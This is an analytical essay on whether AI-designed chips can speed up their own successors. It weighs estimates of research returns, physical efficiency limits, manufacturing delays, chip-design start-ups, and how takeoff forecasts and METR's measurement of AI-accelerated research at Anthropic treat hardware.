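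Davidson and colleagues give world population as an example of a feedback loop that accelerated. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million and 60 years to double from 1.6 billion, because more people grew more food and also had more ideas about how to grow it. Davidson and colleagues expect any such acceleration to end eventually, when r falls below one.

The calculation assumes that AI does all the research. If AI did only 10% of it, doubling the quality of the chips would raise total research effort by 10%, but at r = 2 the next doubling needs a 41% increase. The loop would therefore accelerate by itself only once AI did about 41% of the research, or about 19% at r = 4. Both thresholds assume that human and AI work are interchangeable, and they would be higher if AI couldn't do some essential tasks.

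AI cannot yet fully replace researchers. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that it had tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Where the estimate of five comes from

The main evidence that r is high for chips comes from Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). Davidson divided the growth rate of computing per dollar by the growth rate of cumulative inflation-adjusted spending on semiconductor research.

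| Period | Growth in computing per dollar per year | Growth in cumulative research per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022 (GPUs only) | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

Davidson uses the GPU figure, so one doubling of all hardware research inputs gives about five doublings of computing per dollar. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill then adjust it for a world in which AI does the research:

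1. Research also uses equipment and materials. If thinking makes up 60% of the input, doubling only the thinking gives 0.6 × 5 = 3 doublings.
2. Better chips can run more copies of an AI and can also train a more capable one. The group estimates that this roughly doubles r, to 6.
3. Returns fall as researchers use up the easier ideas, which might lower r to 4.

They lower their estimate of r somewhat further because experts think current chip technology is approaching its limits, but they still expect it to be well above one.

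The starting figure comes from data, but the adjustments are guesses. The conclusion holds without the second step, which is the most generous guess, because r is still 3. Even the lowest estimate in the table, 4.3, gives an r of 2.6 after the first step.

A bigger weakness is the choice of which research to count. Davidson counts research spending across the semiconductor industry, which grew slowly. Nvidia's own research spending grew by about 14% a year from 2005 to 2021. Dividing the 28% growth in computing per dollar by that figure gives an r of 2, not 5. Nvidia's spending on research unrelated to GPUs probably biases this estimate downward, while its chips' benefit from research at TSMC and ASML probably biases it upward.

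The estimate of r also depends on how output is measured. The thousandfold gain in AI performance over a decade that Bill Dally reports is about 69% a year, which would give an r of nearly 5 when compared with Nvidia's spending. But two-fifths of those doublings came from shorter number formats, which have little room left to shrink, and the gain is per chip rather than per dollar. On any of these measures r is probably above one, but the margin may be much smaller than the figure of nearly 5 suggests.

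### Harder ideas and more researchers

The economic study *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) seems to point the other way. It found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity for chips, defined as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, fell by about 6.8% a year.

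The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. Density kept growing at about 35% a year, so the fall in productivity must equal the growth in the number of researchers. That gives

r = 35 ÷ 6.8 = 5.1

almost exactly Davidson's figure. Davidson in fact took most of the data on research spending from Bloom and colleagues. If r is 5, each doubling needs 2<sup>1/5</sup> = 1.15 times as much research as the last. Ideas do get harder to find, by about 15% per doubling. But in a fully automated loop, each doubling would also supply 100% more research.

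Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short reply to the study, makes a similar point. Chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, a 32-million-fold increase. Given that growth, according to the reply, it is unsurprising that the next doubling needs about 25 times as many researchers as the first.

The study still shows that, without the loop, the industry kept up its pace only by constantly adding researchers. If their number had stayed at its 1970s level, progress would have slowed sharply. AI therefore has to supply a growing amount of research just to keep the old pace, and more to beat it.

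### Thinking, experiments and factories

The first adjustment above, from 5 to 3, depends on an assumption about how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. When cumulative research grows by 5.4% a year, the total equals about 18.5 years of research at the current rate. Ten times as much research of every kind would double that total in under two years and, at r = 5.2, raise computing per dollar about 37-fold. But AI would increase the amount of thinking tenfold without increasing the number of experiments.

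One way to combine the two is

research = thinking<sup>0.6</sup> × experiments<sup>0.4</sup>

which gives the factor of 0.6 that Davidson and colleagues use. With experiments held fixed, ten times the thinking gives 4 times the research, and a thousand times the thinking gives 63 times. Thinking can then always make up for missing experiments, at a price. Another formula treats the two more like steps in a production line:

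research = 1 ÷ (0.6 ÷ thinking + 0.4 ÷ experiments)

Under the second formula, ten times as much thinking produces 2.2 times as much research, and a thousand times as much produces 2.5 times, which is the limit. With a thousandfold increase in thinking, the total amount of research doubles in three and a half months under the first formula and in more than seven years under the second.

For small increases in thinking, the two formulas give nearly the same result, so it is hard to tell which is right using the modest changes the industry has seen. Much of the disagreement about the chip technology loop is about which formula is more accurate. Forethought relies on the first, while people who expect experiments to hold back progress are closer to the second.

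AI-designed chips can probably speed up chip design more than process research, the work of finding new materials, transistors and manufacturing steps. A designer's experiments are mostly simulations, synthesis runs and formal checks, which run faster on better chips. A process researcher has to make and measure test wafers and sometimes wait for a new machine. ASML's improvements, for example, reach chip factories only after ASML has built new machines and its customers have installed them.

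AI's published gains in circuits and layouts are all in chip design, where the feedback loop is naturally stronger. They are weak evidence about process research, which makes many of the design gains possible by providing more transistors. They are also weak evidence about the overall r, since Davidson's estimate covers both design and process research.

Phil Trammell argues in a 2026 article, summarised in Epoch AI's publication list *AI software progress*, that automated research may hit a cap even with millions of virtual researchers. People or machines have to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Chip design gives this concern some support, because engineers can optimise many adders at once but have to fit them into one floorplan that meets a single timing target. Past growth in the number of researchers was gradual, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a jump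 from thousands to millions.

### How much room physics leaves

Every chip turns the energy it uses into heat, and physics sets a minimum for each operation. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) starts from Landauer's limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. At that limit, one joule can erase about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and keeping an 8-bit result erases at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to cover intermediate steps. The ceiling is then

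3 × 10<sup>20</sup> ÷ 10 = 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per joule

compared with about 10<sup>13</sup> today. The gap is a factor of about 3 million, or six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in theory go further.

Ordinary silicon will run out much sooner. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, studied CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current chips. They add the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

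E = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage<sup>2</sup>)

The estimates come from random values drawn from a plausible range for each factor. At 16-bit precision, the middle estimate is 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per joule. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>, so efficiency could improve roughly 200-fold, with a range of 50 to 1,000. Jalapeño performs 19 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, about 260 times below the 4-bit estimate, so the newest chips have hardly reduced the gap.

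The formula also shows which gains designers can make. A better circuit needs fewer switches and fewer or shorter wires for each operation, and designers already use AI tools for both. The energy per switch and the capacitance of the wires depend mainly on the manufacturing process. Transistors will probably stop shrinking by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometres, according to Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*.

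At the recent growth rate of 28% a year, the remaining factor of 200 would last about two decades. If the loop worked well, it could use up that room much faster, but continuing would then require a new kind of computing technology, which would depend more on process research than on circuit design. The full six orders of magnitude are therefore a poor guide to what AI-designed circuits could achieve.

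These limits apply to energy efficiency, while r measures computing per dollar. Chips could keep getting cheaper after they stop getting more efficient, and Ho and colleagues note that energy is only a small part of the cost of computing. But a company limited more by electricity than by money, as OpenAI is, gains less from cheaper chips than from more efficient ones.

### Delays between a design and more computing power

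The calculation with r assumed that a better chip helps research as soon as its design is finished. The table shows what happens if each doubling must also wait a fixed time for manufacture, and the next one starts only when the new chips are in use. It assumes r = 2 and a first doubling that takes 24 months of research.

| Doubling | No delay (months) | 12-month delay (months) | 24-month delay (months) |
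|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 36 | 48 |
| 2 | 17 | 29 | 41 |
| 3 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | 32 |
| 5 | 6 | 18 | 30 |
| All five | 67 | 127 | 187 |

With a delay, the doubling time shrinks toward the length of the delay instead of toward zero, however good the research is. A 24-month delay makes five doublings take nearly three times as long as they would without one.

A delay of 24 months is realistic at present. Jalapeño will take about that long to get from tape-out to the bulk of its scheduled output. Several steps make up the time between an idea for a better chip and a large amount of new computing power:

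| Step | Length |
|---|---|
| Verification, before tape-out | About half of project time |
| First samples from the factory | 2 to 4 months |
| A revised version, if the first falls short | About 9 months for Jalapeño, from tape-out to the B0 version being in the factory |
| New factory capacity, if existing lines are full | 2 to 5 years |
| Making as many chips as are already installed | About 12 months |

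Memory and packaging, the step that joins the compute die to its memory, can delay a chip even when its design is finished. Both come from specialised factories. When suppliers are short of capacity, Davidson's estimate of two to five years to build a chip factory is a reasonable guess for these factories too. *GATE* (2025) includes this kind of friction in its economic model of AI automation, where companies face extra costs when they add computing capacity and so can't expand at once.

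A new design doesn't improve the chips already in data centres. Suppose chip output doubles every year, so that factories take a year to make as many chips as already exist. If a new design is twice as good and every factory switches to it immediately, total computing power after one year is only 1.5 times what it would have been with the old design. After two years it is 1.75 times, so the next doubling should already have started before the full benefit of the first arrives.

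Forethought offers several replies, one of which is that AI will shorten the delays by finding faster ways to build factories and make chips. This is plausible for verification and factory planning, which are mostly intellectual work. It is less convincing for making a wafer, because its layers have to be added one after another.

Another reply is that much of the progress avoids the slowest steps. Factories can often start making a new design without new equipment, and Forethought thinks that chip design and ASML's research drive more progress than basic materials science. This helps the design part of the loop, but a design that needs no new equipment does not change the manufacturing process.

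Companies can also overlap their generations, as OpenAI has done by starting work on Jalapeño's successors before the first version entered service. In the table's example, the fifth doubling takes 6 months of research. A team that went straight on to the sixth without waiting for the factory would need about 8 more months, because its AI researchers would still be running on the old chips. The design sent to the factory after 14 months would then be four times as good as the old chips, instead of twice as good. The floor therefore limits how often gains feed back into research, but not how large each gain can be.

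If factories are the bottleneck, AI could build more of them. *The industrial explosion* tentatively estimates that robots with today's physical technology, directed by abundant AI, could double in number in about a year. The estimate is for robots in general, and chip factories are among the hardest things to build. The argument also shifts from chip technology to chip production, where AI has achieved much less.

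Davidson calculated that if annual research spending began to grow at 17% a year instead of about 5%, computing per dollar would take more than ten years to reach its new, faster rate of improvement, because the new research would at first be small compared with the total already done. Automation might instead produce a sudden jump in research, which would shorten that lag.

### Companies founded on the loop

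Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip, founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to pursue this loop. DAC's *Ricursive*, a company profile for the Design Automation Conference, describes the aim as "recursively accelerating the path to artificial superintelligence". According to Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*, the company aims to cut chip design from years to weeks, and it had raised $335 million by January 2026, when it had fewer than ten employees. The last $300 million came in a round that valued the company at $4 billion and included Nvidia's venture capital arm, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Ricursive.

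The investors' case rests on time and labour. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* estimates that a leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months to design and that human labour accounts for 50 to 70% of the design cost. If both figures are right, AI could save a lot of money even without speeding anything up. But even if AI cut design from 24 months to one, manufacturing the new chips and replacing older ones would still take time, so a business that makes chip design cheap could succeed while AI-designed chips remain slow to improve their successors.

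So far Ricursive Intelligence has shown a language model, described in *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*. Ripple is a coding model with 65 billion parameters, a variant of the one that runs the company's chip-design platform. Ripple scored 80.5 on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of coding agents. The best earlier American model with downloadable weights scored 80.1 and is nearly eight times larger. Ricursive says Ripple cost $32 million to develop in total, which it estimates is a tenth of the earlier model's cost.

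Ricursive reports that its training recipe needs as little as one-sixteenth of the computing used by an open recipe called Olmo 3 for similar performance on code, measured on models of about 4 billion parameters. This is an impressive result for a small company, but it belongs to the software loop, because the team fitted the model to Nvidia's existing hardware rather than designing hardware for the model. In its announcement, Ricursive says that the project begins to close the loop between models and hardware, but it doesn't report any chip designed with the platform. Until there is one, the company's main evidence about chips is its founders' record at Google.

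Smaller companies have come closer to producing hardware. Architect Labs, which generated the Redwood accelerator with AI, raised $24 million in June 2026 to compete with custom-chip makers such as Broadcom and Marvell (Dina, 2026, *Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design*). In November, another AI-designed processor, Frostbite, achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of an in-order core, a simple processor that runs instructions strictly in sequence. The figure was 3.83 times on the 15 test programs that had no AI tuning (Downing, 2026, *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*). These tests took place before manufacturing, which causes most of the delay and which neither Frostbite nor Redwood has yet gone through.

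Access to data may determine which of these companies can take the loop further. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an industry analysis from China, divides the start-ups into those that sell design agents to chip companies, those that build training exercises for AI models, and those that design chips themselves. According to the analysis, the third group, which includes Ricursive and Architect Labs, will probably take longest to earn money. Established chip companies hold most real designs, and they may refuse to share them with a start-up that makes its own chips because they see it as a competitor.

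## How much does chip design by AI change forecasts of AI takeoff?

Chip design by AI barely changes forecasts of a fast AI takeoff. It could bring a slow takeoff forward by months, or longer if it kept raising the growth rate of computing power. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and estimates of its length run from less than a year to more than a decade. Forecasters who expect a short takeoff attribute its speed to better software, and most leave AI's work on chips out of their models.

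### How the main forecasts treat chips

Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds gives chips a larger role than most later forecasts do. In Davidson's model, AI can do more tasks as effective compute rises, including tasks in chip and software research, so it speeds up both. Better chips come into use about a year after researchers develop them. Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work to all of it, and the report's best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much effective compute.

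A single improvement in chips makes little difference to an increase that large. If growth were steady over the three years, making every chip 1.5 times as good would save

36 × ln(1.5) ÷ ln(10,000) = 1.6 months

and a 10% improvement would save 11 days. Because of the one-year delay, chip research done in the third year comes too late to count.

In GATE, Epoch AI's 2025 economic model, AI improves chips indirectly. Automation raises income, and investors put part of the increase into chips and into research on hardware and software. The results depend heavily on hardware because AI can take over more work only as effective compute grows, and the model's expansion costs slow that growth.

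*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, goes from an AI that matches the best human programmers to superintelligence in about nine months. Its compute forecast has the world's AI computing power growing 2.25-fold a year, with 1.35-fold coming from better chips and 1.65-fold from making more of them. The forecast doesn't include any speedup from AI in either part, but adding one would hardly change the takeoff, since a new chip takes far longer than nine months to reach bulk production.

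The same group's later AI Futures Model, from December 2025, simulates AI taking over coding and then the choice of experiments. Computing power again follows a preset path, and its growth slows over time. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip research and production. That omission is harmless if takeoff lasts a year, but it probably makes the model's slower takeoffs too slow.

In 2025, Forethought estimated about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years. Both estimates are for a fixed amount of computing power, so better chips would not change them.

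| Forecast | Does AI improve chips? | Delay | How much the result depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model | Yes, by doing chip research | About a year | Somewhat, and more in slow takeoffs |
| GATE | Indirectly, through higher investment | Extra costs for fast expansion | Heavily on computing power, little on AI as a designer |
| *AI 2027* | No | None modelled | Hardly at all |
| AI Futures Model | No | None modelled | Little, unless takeoff lasts several years |
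| Forethought, software only | No | None modelled | Not at all |

### What a better chip is worth in months

A gain in chips is easier to compare with other kinds of AI progress once it is expressed as time. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, making chips better by a factor G is worth

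12 × ln(G) ÷ ln(2.5)

months of growth. For a 10% gain, that is 12 × 0.095 ÷ 0.916, or about 1.2 months.

Only part of this growth comes from better chips. Epoch AI estimates from the sales and prices of 24 chips that, after inflation, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. The rest of the growth, about 1.7-fold a year, comes from higher spending, so the right-hand column of the table compares each gain with the improvement in chips alone.

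| Gain in chips | Months of growth in computing power sold | Months of growth in performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 1.5-fold | 5.3 | 12.2 |
| 2-fold | 9.1 | 20.9 |

AI-made circuits may have made Jalapeño roughly 5% more efficient, under the earlier assumptions about how much of the chip they fill. This gain, shown in the 5% row, equals less than three weeks of growth in computing power.

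These conversions are generous in assuming that every chip sold gets the improvement. If a 10% better design makes up a fifth of sales, the total computing power sold rises by 2%, which is worth about eight days. A gain is also worth less time when growth is faster. The total computing power of all AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate a 10% gain is worth just under a month. Quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, so the 2.5-fold rate is already a slowdown. Epoch AI found hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin, which had not yet appeared in the sales figures.

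Performance per dollar also rises in jumps. It grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A new generation brings a new manufacturing process, more memory and a new architecture at once, so the effect of a few better circuits would be very hard to see in this data.

AI could have a larger effect by making custom chips cheap enough for more companies to design. On paper, Google gets about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar from its Trillium TPU as buyers get from Nvidia's GB300. Epoch AI warns that this comparison favors Google, because Google pays its manufacturing partners' prices while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's high margin. A company that designs its own chips avoids that margin and can buy more chips with the same money. But if the factories are already full, those chips would otherwise have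 gone to another buyer, and the world's computing power stays the same.

### One-off gains and faster growth

A one-off gain keeps computing power a fixed percentage above its old path, while a lasting rise in the growth rate widens the lead every year. The table compares a single 10% gain with a rise in growth from 2.5-fold to 2.75-fold a year, which is equivalent to another 10% gain every year.

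| After | Lead from one 10% gain (months) | Lead from faster growth (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 5 years | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| 10 years | 1.2 | 12.5 |

A one-off gain and faster growth look the same for the first year, so we can't tell them apart from early results in AI chip design. The published improvements, such as smaller multipliers and shorter wires, look more like one-off gains, because an engineer can remove a wasted register only once. They would amount to faster growth only if AI found improvements of similar size in every generation, on top of those that human designers would have found.

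A shorter design cycle also gives mainly a one-off gain. Suppose a chip uses the manufacturing process, memory and ideas available when its design began 24 months earlier. If AI cuts the 24 months to 15, new chips will use technology that is nine months newer. If chips improve at 49% a year, that makes them about 35% better. Later chips will also be only nine months ahead, so chips will keep improving at the old rate. The 35% gain equals 3.9 months of growth in computing power, less than the nine months saved, because a faster design team doesn't bring forward the spending on chips.

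If the cycle kept shrinking by three months every year, chips would move through 15 months of technology every 12 months, and performance per dollar would grow by about 65% a year instead of 49%. But a 24-month cycle would reach zero after eight years, and manufacturing time would stop the shrinking well before then. Shorter cycles could raise the growth rate for longer if designers learned something from each generation that they needed for the next, or if enough research ran on the new chips to speed up development of their successors, creating a feedback loop.

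### Where AI is already speeding up AI development

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has made the best measurement of AI speeding up AI development. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

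The main evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. It is also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

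The public has to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and newer models have nearly reached the maximum score on some of them.

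Even the low estimates are large compared with any gain from chip design. A year at 1.9 times the old pace adds about 11 extra months of progress, and a year at 1.4 times adds about five. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress, it contributed roughly nine months in the first case and four in the second.

To compare these figures with the chip gains, it helps to know how much of AI progress comes from computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, equates a model's capability with its effective compute. If total progress doubled while training compute grew no faster than before, software must have sped up by more than a factor of two. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times. Those figures fit an earlier split in which software supplied between two-thirds and a half of progress:

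(2/3 × 2.5) + 1/3 = 2, and (1/2 × 3) + 1/2 = 2

Computing power then supplied between a third and a half of AI progress. A 10% gain in chips equals 1.2 months of growth in computing power, and so only about two weeks of overall AI progress. The 5% gain from Jalapeño's circuits would equal six to ten days, and only if every chip in use had them.

Google has used AI in chip design longer than most, but in October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

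About a month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may cover different models, or Kavukcuoglu may not have meant that progress had measurably sped up. Neither statement attributes any gains to AI-designed chips.

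So far, the visible speed-up comes from software. Extra computing power also contributed, at least at Google, but companies got most of that power by buying more chips. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which is much faster than chips have been improving.

### If software is enough

Cotra makes the most direct case that hardware will come too late to matter. Besides labour, software research needs computing power for experiments, which AI hasn't sped up. If labour and experiments matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to become roughly 4 to 9 times as productive to make software improve 2 to 3 times as fast.

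Ideas get harder to find in software too, so AI has to keep adding labour to hold the doubled pace. Cotra therefore estimates that AI has increased research labour perhaps 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff have reported informally. If the effect keeps compounding as models improve, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

The factor of 10 is uncertain. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, Kwa's models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. That is a lower bound, and Kwa's colleagues disagree about the assumptions. Staff reports of their own productivity are even weaker evidence.

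On this view, progress at the leading companies should keep accelerating through 2027 even if chip sales continue to grow 2.5-fold a year. Chip design should make no visible difference until after AI has far surpassed human researchers. Any company that starts an AI-designed chip now would receive it in quantity only after the decisive period. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which is consistent with this view. But METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, so the compounding that Cotra describes still depends on AI gaining that ability.

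### If software needs more computing power

The opposing view starts from the same assessment. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments as well. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but the computing used for research is a separate quantity. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher:

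software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

Doubling software progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if research compute grows only as fast as before, but only twice as much of each if labour and research compute rise together. Labour therefore accounts for 55% of the speed-up (log 2 / log 3.5). Multiplying this by METR's 80% gives AI a share of about 44%, which is in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is less than half.

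Tadepalli's argument is weakest where it infers the extra research compute from Anthropic's incentives. According to Bot Mutiny, METR didn't verify how Anthropic divides its computing power, so the increase in research compute could be smaller than the argument requires. An increase is still plausible because Anthropic's spending has grown fourfold a year, and training runs may not have absorbed all of that growth.

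More general evidence weakly supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI warns that estimates of how fast AI software improves could change by close to a factor of ten under different statistical assumptions. Much of the measured improvement may come from better data, or from a few changes to algorithms that help more as training runs get larger. If so, software progress would slow when computing power stopped growing, even with many more AI researchers.

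Companies can escape a chip shortage for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI development, according to Epoch AI, so the leading companies have room to expand their share. If one of them had 10% of the world's AI computing power and increased its own fourfold a year while the total grew 2.6-fold, it would need all of the world's AI chips in a little over five years. Long before that, its growth would depend on how fast factories can make chips. Spending on AI infrastructure is already near $1 trillion a year, so a large acceleration in chip production would require dramatic economic changes.

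Ege Erdil, one of GATE's creators, expects a longer wait than Cotra's extrapolation implies. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as the median date for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI would speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029.

If computing power is the limit, the pace of AI progress should follow chip sales, and Anthropic's speed-up should fade once its spending can no longer outgrow the industry. Chip improvements would then matter much more than they do in *AI 2027*. Suppose, as an extreme case, that software stopped improving and takeoff needed 10,000 times as much computing power. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, that would take ten years. A one-off 1.5-fold gain in chips would save about five months, and raising the growth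 rate to 2.75-fold a year would save about 11 months.

Better chips would also matter more as AI does more of the research. Under Greenblatt's formula, 10% more research compute speeds up software progress by about 4% when people do the research. If AI did all of it, the extra compute would also run 10% more AI researchers, and software progress would speed up by 10%.

Chips that run AI agents well therefore become more valuable as agents do more of the research. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. That is a ratio of about 1.8, equal to more than seven months of growth at 2.5-fold a year. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so companies would use any extra capacity at once. But Epoch AI's figure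 covers all chips sold, and AI contributed little to the design of most of them.
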